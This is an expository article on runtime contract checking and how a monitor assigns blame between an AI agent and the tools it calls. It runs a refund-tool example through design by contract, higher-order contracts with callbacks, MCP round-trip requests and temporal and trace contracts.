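# Runtime contract checking and blame assignment between AI agents and their tools

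## What are contracts, tools and blame?

Runtime contract checking is a technique from programming-language research for deciding which of two pieces of software broke an agreement between them. A programmer writes down what the caller must ensure before a call and what the called program must deliver after it. A separate program, the monitor, checks these conditions while the system runs. When a condition fails, the monitor identifies the program responsible for meeting it, which researchers call assigning blame.

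Programmers first used the technique for functions and modules inside ordinary software. The same problem now arises when AI agents send requests to databases, payment systems and other services. When a request goes wrong, either the agent requested something it should not have, or the service failed to do what it was supposed to do. Contracts can show which of these happened, if someone wrote down beforehand what each side was required to do.

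### How an agent calls a tool

A language model on its own only produces output, usually text. To look something up or change something, it needs a tool, which is a function or remote service that performs the operation. An ordinary program called the harness connects the model to its tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

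The harness first sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it returns a request, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the example of a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and notes that hundreds of calls can occur before the user sees a reply. The trace is the recorded sequence of calls, arguments and results.

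Writers use "agent" and "harness" in different ways. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, uses "agent" for the harness alone. A wider sense, the model together with its harness, suits contract checking better, because a tool receives a single request, which doesn't show whether a bad argument came from the model or from the code that parsed the model's reply. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools as part of the harness, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word only for the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. Only the narrower meaning of "harness" leaves a boundary between agent and tool where a monitor could sit.

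Many tools come from a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agents that connect to it. The server may run on the user's own machine or across the internet. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to these servers, in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A server lists its tools on request, and each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the form of the arguments (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs, the full conversation stays on the agent's side, and servers cannot access one another's contents (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The July 2026 version made every request self-contained, so a server can no longer rely on a session to link calls. In its release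 post, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A server is not told why the model made a request, and Anthropic points out that the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never its implementation. Responsibility for guardrails is also divided. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. Because the agent and the server cannot inspect each other and often belong to different companies, they need a written statement of what each can rely on the other to do.

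### From Hoare's triple to design by contract

The practice of stating conditions before and after a piece of code is nearly as old as programming. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it from a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, through Robert Floyd's work of 1967, to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation from which the modern form descends:

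{P} C {Q}

Here C is a program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. (Hoare himself wrote P {Q} R, with Q for the program.)

One of Hoare's examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction, using nonnegative whole numbers. The program sets r to x and q to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The precondition is "true", so the caller has no obligations, and the postcondition is that x = r + y × q with r smaller than y. For x = 17 and y = 5, the program stops at q = 3 and r = 2, and 2 + 5 × 3 = 17. For y = 0, it never stops, because subtracting zero leaves r unchanged. The triple still holds because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare listed the lack of a basis for proving termination as a deficiency of his rules.

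Hoare's triple relates a program to two conditions but doesn't specify who is responsible for each. Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" added that responsibility. David Parnas had proposed describing software components with logical assertions in 1972, but *Behavioral Software Contracts*, a literature survey by Findler (2014), credits Meyer with building the first full contract system.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains contracts using the example of a courier service in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other. The client gets the delivery, and the courier does not have to deal with parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule says that, if the contract is complete,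 a client who meets the stated conditions has a right to the result, and the courier cannot add further conditions.

In software, the client is the calling routine and the supplier is the routine it calls. Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, has a `require` clause for the precondition and an `ensure` clause for the postcondition. A postcondition can use `old` to refer to a value at the start of the call. In Meyer's example, a routine that adds a child to a tree node requires that the new child exist and ensures that the number of children equals the old number plus one. A missing clause counts as "true", which any state satisfies, so it imposes no obligation.

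Eiffel also has class invariants, which are conditions on an object that apply across calls. In a binary tree, for instance, the parent of a node's left child must be that node. The invariant must hold once the object exists, and every routine that outside callers can use must leave it true on exit if it was true on entry. It may be temporarily false while a routine runs.

Meyer makes exactly one party responsible for each condition. Either the condition is in the precondition and the client guarantees it, or the routine's own code handles the case. This goes against defensive programming, in which both sides check everything. Meyer argues that such duplication adds complexity and therefore more places for mistakes. The designer chooses how to divide the work. A "demanding" routine has a strong precondition and leaves more work to its clients, while a "tolerant" one accepts more cases and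 does more itself. A party that must guarantee a condition does not always have to test it, since an earlier step may already have made it true.

### The refund contract

For example, an online shop might have an agent that can call the tool `refund(order, amount)`. On one order, the shop has collected 120 euros from the customer and refunded 30. Both totals are in the shop's ledger.

The precondition is that the amount is positive and at most what remains:

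0 < amount ≤ captured − refunded

For this order the upper limit is 120 − 30 = 90 euros. The postcondition has two clauses. The ledger's refunded total must rise by exactly the amount:

refunded after the call = refunded before the call + amount

The tool must also report "done" only if the total did rise by that amount. In the form that Meyer uses for the courier, the contract looks like this:

| Party | Obligation | Benefit |
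|---|---|---|
| Agent (client) | Request an amount above 0 and at most 90 euros | The refunded total rises by exactly that amount, and "done" can be relied on |
| Refund tool (supplier) | Raise the refunded total by exactly the amount, and report "done" only if that happened | No need to handle amounts outside the range |

Together the two conditions preserve the invariant that the shop never refunds more than it captured. If the amount is at most captured − refunded before the call, then refunded + amount, which the postcondition requires as the new refunded total, is at most captured. This assumes that nothing else changes either total during the call.

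A monitor for this contract needs to read the ledger, because the 120 and the 30 are in neither the request nor the reply. The request contains an order and an amount, and the reply may contain only the word "done".

### Contracts, schemas and proofs

A type states what kind of value a program expects, such as a number or a piece of text. A schema lists the fields of a structured message and the form of each. The dissertation *Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002) places these syntactic contracts at the lowest of four levels of agreement between components. The second level is behavioural contracts, which are the preconditions and postconditions described here. The third covers the order and timing of operations, and the fourth covers quality of service, such as limits on time or memory.

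Findler's examples come from DrScheme, a programming environment. One of its functions sets the relative sizes of the panes in a window. Its argument must be a list of positive numbers, one for each pane, that add up to 1. An ordinary type can express that the argument is a list of numbers, but most practical type systems of the time could not express that its length matches the number of panes, let alone that the numbers add up to 1. Another function, which simulates a click on a button, requires the button to be visible and enabled at that moment, which depends on everything the user has done so far.

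The refund tool has the same gap. A schema can require the amount to be a positive number, but it cannot fix the upper limit, because the limit differs from order to order and falls with every refund. Anthropic calls tool use "a contract between your application and the model". That contract covers which operations exist and the shape of their inputs and outputs, so it belongs to Findler's syntactic level.

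Contracts also differ from proofs in being checked while the program runs. Hoare wanted programmers to prove a triple before running the program, and complained that they instead tried the program on some cases and then believed it would always work. Unlike a proof, which covers every possible run, a runtime check covers only the current one. Eiffel used runtime checks and let the developer choose how much to monitor, from nothing to every assertion. By default, it checked only preconditions. Meyer reasoned that a released library can usually be trusted to some extent, while the new code that calls it may still be full of mistakes.

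Findler gave several reasons in 2002 for preferring runtime checks. Contract languages are so expressive that proving a contract in advance is in general intractable. The verification tools available then missed some errors and reported false ones, and they needed long computations and training that most programmers lacked. Better tools can weaken the objections about computation time and training, but agents add a further difficulty because the triple {P} C {Q} guarantees Q only if P held before C ran. A flawless proof of the refund tool would therefore show that the tool meets its obligations under the contract, but not that the agent does, since the refund amount comes from a trained model whose next request nobody can predict by reading a program's text.

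Runtime checks are also limited for tools that act on the world, because a postcondition can only be checked after the action. A precondition check can stop a payment before it happens, but by the time a postcondition check fails, the money may already have been transferred.

### Four meanings of "fault"

Contract checking has to distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday talk about fault: the blame verdict, the cause, the defect and legal responsibility. Meyer's courier example shows how they can differ. Suppose a client hands over a 6-kilogram parcel, the courier's bicycle rack breaks, and the parcel arrives a day late.

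The monitor blames the client because the limit was 5 kilograms. This verdict is mechanical and holds only relative to the contract. If the limit had been 7 kilograms, the monitor would have blamed the courier for the same events. Findler and Matthias Felleisen made blame a subject of study in its own right in 2002. Findler's dissertation gives the word a moral sense, saying in a footnote that programmers should answer for shoddy craftsmanship. The monitor's procedure does not depend on that view, since it only compares values with conditions and prints the name of the party it blames.

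The causes of the late delivery are all the things without which it would not have happened, and there is usually more than one. The excess weight is one cause, and a pothole may be another, even though the contract does not mention potholes.

The defect is the mistake that somebody has to repair. If the client's scale reads a kilogram too low, the scale needs repair, and a sterner warning to the client would change nothing. Meyer calls a violated condition "always the manifestation of a software bug", and places the bug in the caller when a precondition fails and in the routine when a postcondition fails. But a bug can show up some distance from the mistake that caused it, and different mistakes can produce the same symptom. Anthropic reports that in an early version of its hosted agents, a bug in the harness, a packet lost from the event stream and a container that had gone offline all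 looked the same from outside, and an engineer had to open a shell inside the container to find out which it was.

Legal responsibility means having to pay or answer for the loss. It depends on statutes, the commercial terms between the parties and what a court considers reasonable care. The scale's manufacturer might owe the client compensation even if it was never a party to the courier's contract, but a monitor that checks only that contract cannot assign blame to the manufacturer.

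## When a check fails on a single call, who is at fault?

When a single call takes ordinary values as arguments, such as an order number and an amount, the monitor blames the caller if the precondition fails. If the precondition holds and the postcondition fails, the monitor blames the tool. Greenberg (2016) writes in *Space-Efficient Latent Contracts* that in this setting it is "very clear who is to blame".

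*Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function f that accepts whole numbers greater than 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. If a program calls f with 5, the program is at fault. If it calls f with 12 and gets back 150, f is at fault. The monitor only has to test one condition when the call starts and another when it returns, unless an argument is something the tool will call later, such as a callback.

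### Why a tool owes nothing after an improper call

The agent's obligation is the precondition P. The tool's obligation is an implication, P → Q: if P held before the call, then Q holds after it. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. When P is false, the tool has therefore met its obligation no matter what it did:

agent at fault = not P

tool at fault = P and not Q

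These two lines cannot both be true, so a single check of a single contract never blames both parties.

Meyer's *Design by Contract* says that a routine "is not bound to do anything" when a call violates its precondition, and compares it to a house builder who has received no land. Meyer adds that the easiest routine to implement is one whose precondition is "false". No call to it can be correct, so any code will do.

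A monitor may also have skipped a check, or been unable to make it. That gives three possible results for each condition and nine combinations:

| | Postcondition held | Postcondition failed | Postcondition not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precondition held** | No one | Tool | Agent cleared, tool undetermined |
| **Precondition failed** | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| **Precondition not checked** | Tool cleared, agent undetermined | Undetermined, but one of the two | Undetermined |

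The agent is at fault in every case in the middle row, even when the result was fine. Similarly, someone who sends an overweight parcel breaks the courier's contract even if the parcel arrives on time.

In the bottom row, a good result clears the tool, because it either met the postcondition or was not required to. A bad result means that the tool broke the contract if the precondition held, and that the agent did if it didn't. The monitor cannot tell whether the precondition held, so the correct verdict is "undetermined". The right-hand column includes effects that the monitor cannot observe, such as whether the money reached the customer's bank account.

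### The monitor, step by step

Findler's dissertation describes a compiler that builds the monitor from the contract. For each method with a contract, the compiler generates a wrapper method and redirects calls to it. The wrapper takes the name of the calling class as an extra argument. It tests the precondition and blames the calling class if the test fails. Otherwise it runs the original method, tests the postcondition and blames the method's own class, the supplier, if that test fails. The class names serve as blame labels. The compiler can write the supplier's name into the wrapper in advance, but the caller's name has to come with each call because many classes may use the same method.

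A monitor for the refund tool can have the same structure:

```
checked_refund(caller, order, amount):
    left = captured(order) - refunded(order)
    if not (0 < amount <= left):
        return blame(caller, "amount_in_range")

    old = refunded(order)
    reply = refund(order, amount)

    if refunded(order) != old + amount:
        return blame("refund tool", "total_rises_by_amount")
    return reply
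```

The monitor has to save the old total before the call, because afterwards the ledger shows only the new one. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes the ledger in the meantime. If the monitor cannot read the ledger, it should report "undetermined" rather than treat the check as passed.

The functions `captured` and `refunded` must only read state. Meyer warns that any function used in a contract must not change the program's state, because the check itself could then cause a fault.

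The second argument of `blame` names the clause that failed. Eiffel Software, which develops the Eiffel language, recommends such labels in its tutorial because the error message can then show which condition was violated. The code omits the clause about reporting "done". Checking it would not change who is blamed, because a false "done" means the total did not rise by the right amount, so the other clause has failed too.

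### Two refunds that go wrong

In both cases, the shop has collected 120 euros on the order and refunded 30, so 90 are left.

**Case A.** The agent asks for 100. The test 0 < 100 ≤ 90 fails, and the monitor blames the agent without running the tool.

In **Case B**, the agent requests one payment of 50. The test 0 < 50 ≤ 90 passes, and the monitor saves the old total of 30. The tool has a bug and pays twice. The total should now be 80, but the ledger shows 130, so the monitor blames the tool.

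If the monitor in case A had let the request through and the tool had paid it, the ledger would also show 130 (30 + 100). Either way, the shop would have refunded 10 euros more than it collected. Someone who sees only the final balance cannot tell the cases apart.

Blame also depends on the number of requests. Suppose the agent asks for 50 twice and the tool pays 50 each time. The total again ends at 130, but now the agent is at fault because its first request brings the total to 80, leaving 40, and its second asks for 50.

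### How the tool becomes a scapegoat

A monitor that tests only the postcondition can blame a tool for handling a bad request sensibly. Suppose that such a monitor receives the request for 100 from case A. The postcondition calls for a new total of 30 + 100 = 130. The verdict then depends on how the tool handles a request that it should never have received:

| What the tool does | New total | Verdict from the postcondition alone | Verdict from both checks |
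|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 | 130 | No one | Agent |
| Pays the 90 that are left | 120 | Tool | Agent |
| Refuses to pay | 30 | Tool | Agent |

The postcondition-only monitor does not flag the tool that paid too much, and it blames the tools that stayed within the limit. It never blames the agent, which caused the problem in all three rows.

Eiffel has no setting that would produce this result, because every level of monitoring that tests postconditions also tests preconditions. Meyer lists four levels: no checks, preconditions only, preconditions and postconditions, and both plus invariants. Leaving out the postcondition is less harmful, because a monitor that tests only preconditions never blames the agent for the tool's mistake. However, it misses every failure of the tool, including the double payment in case B.

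People who investigate an incident afterwards can easily be in the same position as a monitor that checks only postconditions. The wrong balance is still in the ledger, but the balance at the time of the request may be lost unless somebody recorded it.

### Blocking the call or logging it

When a precondition fails, the monitor can block the call, as in the pseudocode above, or record the violation and let the call run. The choice affects how much damage the call can do but not the verdict, since the agent is at fault in every cell of the middle row.

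Blocking the request in case A prevents the 100-euro refund. Letting it run shows how the tool handles an improper request but can affect later calls. Huisman notes in the lecture slides *Design by Contract* that a method called improperly may violate the invariant as well as the postcondition. If the tool pays the 100 euros, refunds on the order total 130 euros against 120 collected, so the amount left is −10. No positive amount is at most −10, so every later refund request on that order also fails the precondition, and the monitor blames whichever agent sends it.

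C++ programmers have long argued about contracts, and this choice has been a large part of the dispute. In C++26, the new version of the language, a program's build settings can determine whether it ignores a contract, reports a violation and continues, or stops. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that the draft standard failed its first approval ballot after five national standards bodies voted against it over contracts. In November 2026 the C++ committee adopted a label that marks a particular contract as always enforced, which several of these bodies had called their main request. Execution cannot continue past a violation of a contract with this label, whatever settings apply elsewhere in the program. The committee then voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send the standard out again with contracts included.

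The label lets the person who writes a contract make a decision that would otherwise belong to whoever builds the program. Agent tools could use a similar arrangement. A shop might always enforce the limit on refunds, because money is hard to get back, but only log violations for a tool that reads order histories. Logging also suits a new contract, because enforcing a mistaken condition would stop legitimate work.

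Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* allows three responses to a failure: try again with a different strategy, stop in an orderly way and report the failure to the caller, or, in rare cases, continue because the alarm was false. Its example of retrying is a routine that sends a message over an unreliable network and gives up after 100 failed attempts. After a blocked call, a harness can likewise pass the error back to the model and tell it that only 90 euros are left, so that its next request can be valid. The harness also needs a limit on attempts, because the model may keep producing the same request.

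### Should the tool check as well?

A programmer who doesn't trust the agent might add the same test to the refund tool itself. That would break Meyer's rule that only one side handles each condition. He points out that duplicate tests add complexity and that a supplier often lacks the information to deal with a bad request. For instance, when a program tries to remove an element from an empty general-purpose stack, only that program has the information to determine what should happen next.

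Some programmers object that strict preconditions force every client to repeat the same test. Meyer answers that if all clients would handle the bad case the same way, the designer should move that handling into the routine and relax the precondition. If they would handle it differently, each client needs its own test anyway.

Meyer's argument assumes that the client can guarantee the precondition. Eiffel Software restricts contracts to relations between two software modules, excluding those between software and a human or an external device. It recommends ordinary tests for mistaken user input. In course slides, Gotshalks (2009) gives the example of an input routine whose precondition is that the user presses a numeric key, and calls this "wishful thinking" because a person can press any key. Gotshalks proposes an input subsystem that converts unreliable messages from outside into reliable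 ones, so the rest of the program can work with contracts.

A language model is software, but as a caller it resembles a human user. When an ordinary program breaks a precondition, its author can find and correct the faulty line, but no programmer wrote a line that set the model's amount to 100 euros. Every request from a model therefore needs a check, and the designer has to decide whether to put that check in the harness, the tool or the monitor.

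The check can go in the harness, which is ordinary code and so can look up the 90 euros and hold back a request for 100. The harness then serves as the input subsystem, so the agent as a whole can guarantee the precondition and the tool can stay demanding, as Meyer prefers. This works well when one company runs both sides, but the operator of a public tool server cannot tell whether other people's harnesses run the check.

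The agent also needs access to the relevant figures. Eiffel requires everything a precondition mentions to be available to the client, because otherwise even a client acting in good faith could not check it. A shop that gives agents no way to look up the remaining amount should not hold them responsible for staying below it.

**In the tool.** The designer can make the tool tolerant by changing the contract. The precondition becomes "true", so every request satisfies it. The postcondition now requires the total to rise by the requested amount if that amount is in range. Otherwise, the total must stay the same and the tool must reply "refused".

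The condition still appears on only one side, so this design is consistent with Meyer's rule, but it changes the verdict in case A. If the agent asks for 100 and the tool refuses, nobody has broken the contract. If the tool pays, the tool is at fault, whereas under the demanding contract the agent is at fault for the same events. The shop's money is safer, but its violation log no longer shows that the agent asked for too much, so the shop has to log refusals separately.

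For some operations, a tolerant contract is the only practical one. Meyer's example in *Design by Contract* is a routine that solves a system of linear equations. The precondition would be that the matrix is regular, meaning that a unique solution exists, but testing this takes essentially the same work as solving the system. Meyer instead lets the routine try and then report whether it succeeded. A refund tool may similarly have to contact the payment provider to find out whether the provider will accept a refund.

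The check can go in the monitor, which tests the precondition on every call and blocks calls that fail. The contract can then stay demanding, and the programmer writes the condition only once, in the contract, which avoids the duplication that Meyer criticises. The agent is still responsible for improper requests, but they never reach the tool.

This arrangement departs from the usual advice on when to switch checks off. According to *Programming "By Contract"*, a university course page, programmers can remove contract checks after development but always need input checks. Eiffel Software likewise says it is usually appropriate to turn monitoring off in a released system, or to reduce it to preconditions, because the checks make no difference to a program without bugs. A model's requests can contain mistakes, so the precondition check on an agent's call is an input check and has to stay on.

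A second test inside the tool can still be worthwhile where a mistake would be expensive, because some calls may never pass through the monitor. In Findler's system, code compiled without the contract checker calls the original method directly, and nothing tests the contract. A refund tool has the same gap if an old script can call it without going through the monitor. However, with a second test, somebody has to keep two copies of the limit in agreement. If the tool's copy is out of date and the tool refuses a proper request for 85 euros, the monitor will blame the tool.

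## Who is at fault when a call passes along something that will be called later?

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `settle`, which calculates the refund for an order itself but needs approval before it pays. The agent gives `settle` a callback, `approve(amount)`, a function that the tool will call later. The callback accepts only amounts up to 90 euros, the most the shop can still refund on the order, and it must return yes or no.

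When the tool calls `approve`, the two switch roles, because the tool is now calling the agent's code. A monitor that held the agent responsible for everything about its argument would blame the agent if the tool asked for approval of 100 euros, even though the tool chose that amount. Greenberg notes that it is "harder to tell who calls whom" in such programs. Researchers use the term "higher-order contract" for a contract on a value that a program will call later.

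### Why the monitor has to wait

The monitor can test an ordinary argument, such as 100, as soon as the call starts. To test `approve` then, it would have to show that the callback returns yes or no for every amount up to 90. Trying all 9,000 amounts in whole cents would not be enough, because the callback may ask a person or read a database, so its answers may change later. Findler and Felleisen give similar examples, including a function that reads its results from a file. *Higher-Order Symbolic Execution via Contracts* (2011) uses a function whose argument must itself be a function that turns even numbers into even numbers. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary function does that.

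Watching the calls inside the tool's own code is not enough either, since `settle` may store the callback or hand it to another program.

Findler and Felleisen postpone the check until the callback is called. The monitor wraps the callback, much as Findler's compiler wraps methods, and gives the tool the wrapped version. The tests run no matter which program calls it, and each failure comes with a concrete value, such as 100, as evidence.

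One of their practical cases comes from DrScheme, where an extension could register a function that adds a panel to the preferences window. DrScheme called the function only when the user opened that window. Without wrappers, a programmer would have had to find every place that might call a registered function and add a test there, often in other people's code.

The wrapper checks a callback only when the tool calls it, so a faulty callback goes unnoticed if the tool never uses it. A failure can also appear long after the agent handed the callback over, so the error report needs to show both where the contract was attached and where it failed.

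### The two rules

Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, in *Correct Blame for Contracts* (2011), write the monitor as an operation called mon. In plain notation, it looks like this:

mon[k, l](C, v)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The value to monitor, which may be a function |
| C | The contract on that value |
| k | The blame label of the party that supplies the value |
| l | The blame label of the party that uses the value |
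| flat(p) | A flat contract, which tests an ordinary value with the condition p |
| A → B | A function contract, with A for the argument and B for the result |
| λx. … | A new function that takes an argument x |

The original notation has a third label, j, for the origin of the contract, which matters when the contract's own code misbehaves.

The rule for flat contracts performs a test:

```
mon[k, l](flat(p), v)
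    becomes   if p(v) then v, else blame k
```

The rule for function contracts builds the wrapper:

```
mon[k, l](A → B, f)
    becomes   λx. mon[k, l](B, f(mon[l, k](A, x)))
```

When someone calls the wrapper with x, the monitor checks x against A. It swaps the labels for this check because the user of f supplies x. It then passes x to f and checks the result against B, keeping the labels in their original order because the supplier of f is responsible for what f returns.

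Only the flat rule assigns blame, and it always blames the party whose label comes first. The function rule determines the order of the labels. If A or B is itself a function contract, the monitor applies the function rule again.

For the ordinary refund tool, these rules give the same verdicts as before. The tool supplies `refund` and the agent uses it, so the monitor starts with the labels [tool, agent]. The swap puts the agent first for the amount, and the tool stays first for the result.

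Findler and Felleisen also translated their rules into a wrapper function that an ordinary program can run, and proved that the two versions agree.

### The approval callback, step by step

The contract on `settle` is:

(up_to_90 → yes_or_no) → report

The part in brackets is the contract on the callback. The last part, `report`, requires the tool to return either "paid" or "not paid". The tool supplies `settle`, so the monitor starts with:

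```
mon[tool, agent]((up_to_90 → yes_or_no) → report, settle)
```

The agent calls `settle` and passes `approve`. The function rule swaps the labels on the argument:

```
mon[tool, agent](report,
    settle(mon[agent, tool](up_to_90 → yes_or_no, approve)))
```

The monitor has not tested anything yet. It has only wrapped the callback, with the agent first because the agent supplied it. Now the tool calls the wrapped callback with 100, and the function rule applies again:

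```
mon[agent, tool](yes_or_no,
    approve(mon[tool, agent](up_to_90, 100)))
```

The flat rule tests 100 ≤ 90, which is false. The first label on that check is the tool, so the monitor blames the tool for breaking the callback's precondition. The agent's code for `approve` never runs.

In another run, the tool asks about 60 euros. The amount passes the test and the callback runs, but it returns "maybe". A language model could easily produce such an answer if the harness passes its text on unchecked. The remaining check is:

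```
mon[agent, tool](yes_or_no, "maybe")
```

The test fails, and this time the monitor blames the agent.

The labels on the amount swapped places twice. The first swap put the agent's label first, because the agent supplied the callback, and the second put the tool's label first again, because the tool supplied the callback's argument. Findler and Felleisen turn this into a rule based on the number of arrows that have a given condition somewhere on their left. If the number is even, the function under contract is responsible for the condition, and if it is odd, the function's caller is.

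The rule also works for deeper nesting. Suppose that `settle` passes `approve` a function instead of an amount. The agent's code can call this function with a currency to get the proposed refund in that currency. The contract is then ((currency → number) → yes_or_no) → report:

| Condition | Arrows with the condition on their left | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| currency | 3 | Agent |
| number | 2 | Tool |
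| yes_or_no | 1 | Agent |
| report | 0 | Tool |

The monitor blames the agent if the agent's code requests a currency that does not exist, and blames the tool if the tool's function returns a word instead of a number.

### Callbacks that change things

A callback can also cause harm while it runs. Suppose `settle` finds 90 euros left on the order and calls `approve(90)`. Before answering, the agent's callback sends a separate refund request for 50 euros, which raises the refunded total from 30 to 80. The callback then returns yes, and `settle` pays the 90 euros. The refunded total is now 170 euros, though only 120 were collected.

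Every value in this exchange had the right form. To catch the problem, the callback's contract needs a postcondition that the callback leaves the refunded total unchanged. Findler and Felleisen's wrapper can save the relevant state before it runs the callback and compare it afterwards. In the example, it would find 80 instead of 30 and blame the agent before `settle` pays. DrScheme used the same technique to stop one extension from removing other extensions' panels from the preferences window.

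### Callbacks in agent systems

Tool servers often need something from the agent's side during a call. Until July 2026, MCP let a server send its own request to the client, the part of the agent's software that talks to the server, while the original call stayed open. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) lists three kinds of request: a question for the user (which MCP calls elicitation), use of the client's language model (sampling), and a query about which folders the server should work in.

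The current version of the Model Context Protocol no longer supports requests from the server to the client. According to the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server that needs input now ends the call with a result that lists its questions. The client collects the answers and resends the original request with them attached.

Every message is now part of an ordinary call from agent to tool, so the rule for single calls applies and gives the same verdicts as label swapping. If the server asks for approval of 100 euros, the question is part of its reply, so the tool is responsible for it. If the agent answers "maybe", the answer is an argument of the repeated request, so the agent is responsible for it.

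The protocol makes the answer easier to check than the question. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server sends a schema for the answer, which can require a Boolean value or a number within fixed limits, but the protocol has no schema for the facts in the question. In the holiday booking example in Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients*, the price of $3,000 appears only in descriptive text. A monitor enforcing the 90-euro limit would need to extract the amount from a sentence, unless the shop adds a separate field for it.

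The user can decline or dismiss a question without breaking the contract, and the server must handle both cases. The server also must not assume the client will send the request again. For sensitive information, such as a password, the server gives the user a web address instead. The client then receives only the user's agreement to open the page, so a monitor between client and server cannot check what the user entered there.

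The monitor's location also affects what it can record. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to the official Python kit, explains that the client normally passes each question to a callback the developer has registered, repeats the request, and returns only the final result. By default, it stops after ten rounds. A log of final results would therefore miss a request for approval of 100 euros. Developers who want to record or refuse individual questions have to run this loop themselves.

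The repeated request can also lead to blaming the wrong party. A server may give the client a token, `requestState`, that holds the state of the unfinished call. The client must return it unchanged, so a token that fails verification looks like the client's fault. According to the guide, however, the most common cause is that the server lacks the key that sealed the token, because it has restarted or is a different copy of the server. The error message is the same for every cause, and the real reason appears only in the server's log, so a monitor with access only to the messages should report "undetermined".

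Nesting can also go deeper when a server uses the client's model through sampling, because the server can give that model tools to call. The agent is then responsible for what it passes to those tools, and the server for what they return, as in the currency example. Model Context Protocol (2026) has deprecated sampling, so new software should not adopt it, but deprecated features remain for at least twelve months under the project's policy.

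A result can also be something the agent uses later. In MCP's extension for long-running tasks, the server returns a handle, and the agent uses it to ask about progress. The blame labels do not swap for a result, so the agent is still responsible for its later requests and the server for its later replies.

Suppose a main agent starts a sub-agent and gives it access to the refund tool. If the sub-agent requests 100 euros, the monitor blames the main agent, because the wrapper around the tool carries the main agent's label. The main agent can change this by attaching another contract when it passes the tool on. This adds a wrapper that names the sub-agent as the user, checks the request first and blames the sub-agent if the check fails. A harness that starts sub-agents should therefore wrap each tool again at every handover. Across a network, this works only if the calls pass through the monitor.

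Scheduled calls can fail because the world changes while they wait. An agent might schedule a 90-euro refund for midnight while 90 euros can still be refunded. If another refund reduces that amount to 40 before then, the midnight request breaks the precondition and the monitor blames the agent. The scheduler would be at fault only if it broke its own contract, for instance by running the job at the wrong time. The agent can avoid the problem by scheduling a job that looks up the remaining amount when it runs.

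### Rules about order and timing

Some agreements concern when a program may make a call. The agent might allow `settle` to use `approve` only until `settle` returns. Disney, Flanagan and McCarthy, in *Temporal Higher-Order Contracts* (2011), developed contracts for rules of this kind. Their monitor treats calls and returns as a sequence of events. In their notation, the rule for `approve` is:

```
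not ... ret(settle, _) ... call(approve, _)
```

Three dots stand for any series of events, and the underscore stands for any value. The line therefore forbids any call to `approve` after `settle` returns. The rule covers only the callback that the agent passed in that call, so other programs with their own permission can still use the same function.

Suppose that `settle` leaks the callback to an analytics service, which calls it an hour later. The monitor blames `settle`, even though the analytics service made the call and the agent's code received it. Disney and colleagues describe the same case with a sorting routine that passes on a comparison function. The third party is using the wrapper that the monitor made for the sorting routine, and the sorting routine accepted the time limit. Looking up the sender of the late call in a log would identify the wrong party.

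Their monitor stops the program at the first event that the contract forbids and blames the module that sent it. It can enforce "never call this after returning", because a single event breaks that rule, but not "call back eventually", because the callback could still come later. An agent that waits for a reply therefore needs a contract with a deadline.

Such rules are common, but programmers usually don't write them down. Disney and colleagues examined 600 functions in the standard library of Racket, the successor to the language used for DrScheme. They found that 519 should return without calling any outside code. Another 51 may call a function passed to them, but only before they return, and 17 may do so only after they return. The other 13 had few constraints.

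*Trace contracts* (Moy and Felleisen, 2023) lets programmers write a condition on values from many calls. Its first example is a Racket function that reports how much memory a program has allocated since it started. According to the function's documentation, the number should never fall, but in 2020 a developer noticed periodic dips. Suppose the function returns 100, then 200, then 0. Each value is a valid number, so a contract that checks each call separately finds nothing wrong. A trace contract compares each value with the earlier ones and, on the third call, blames the function.

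For this contract, the monitor has to keep only the latest number, so it doesn't reread the whole trace after every call. In nine test programs, the trace mechanism added between 1% and 17% to the running time, not counting the time spent checking the programmers' own conditions.

One of these programs generates mazes using a fixed supply of random numbers. In the original version, changing the size of the supply caused a contract violation without useful blame information. A trace contract that counted the draws pointed directly to the problem. Moy and Felleisen contrast this with runtime verification, a related field whose tools check event sequences from outside the program and traditionally report violations late and without blame.

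When several parties contribute to a trace, the last one may not be the only one that matters. Suppose two agents share a refund limit of 90 euros and each requests 50. A trace contract on their requests blames the second agent, whose request broke the limit. Moy and Felleisen's system has an optional clause that makes the report name every party that contributed values, which here would include the first agent.

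A caller can also have a duty that falls due only after the call returns. *Context-aware Trace Contracts* (2023) discusses a procedure that works on a file and relies on its caller to close the file afterwards. Similarly, a refund tool could reserve money and require the agent to confirm or release it within an hour. If the agent does neither, the agent is at fault, even though the call to the tool ended normally.

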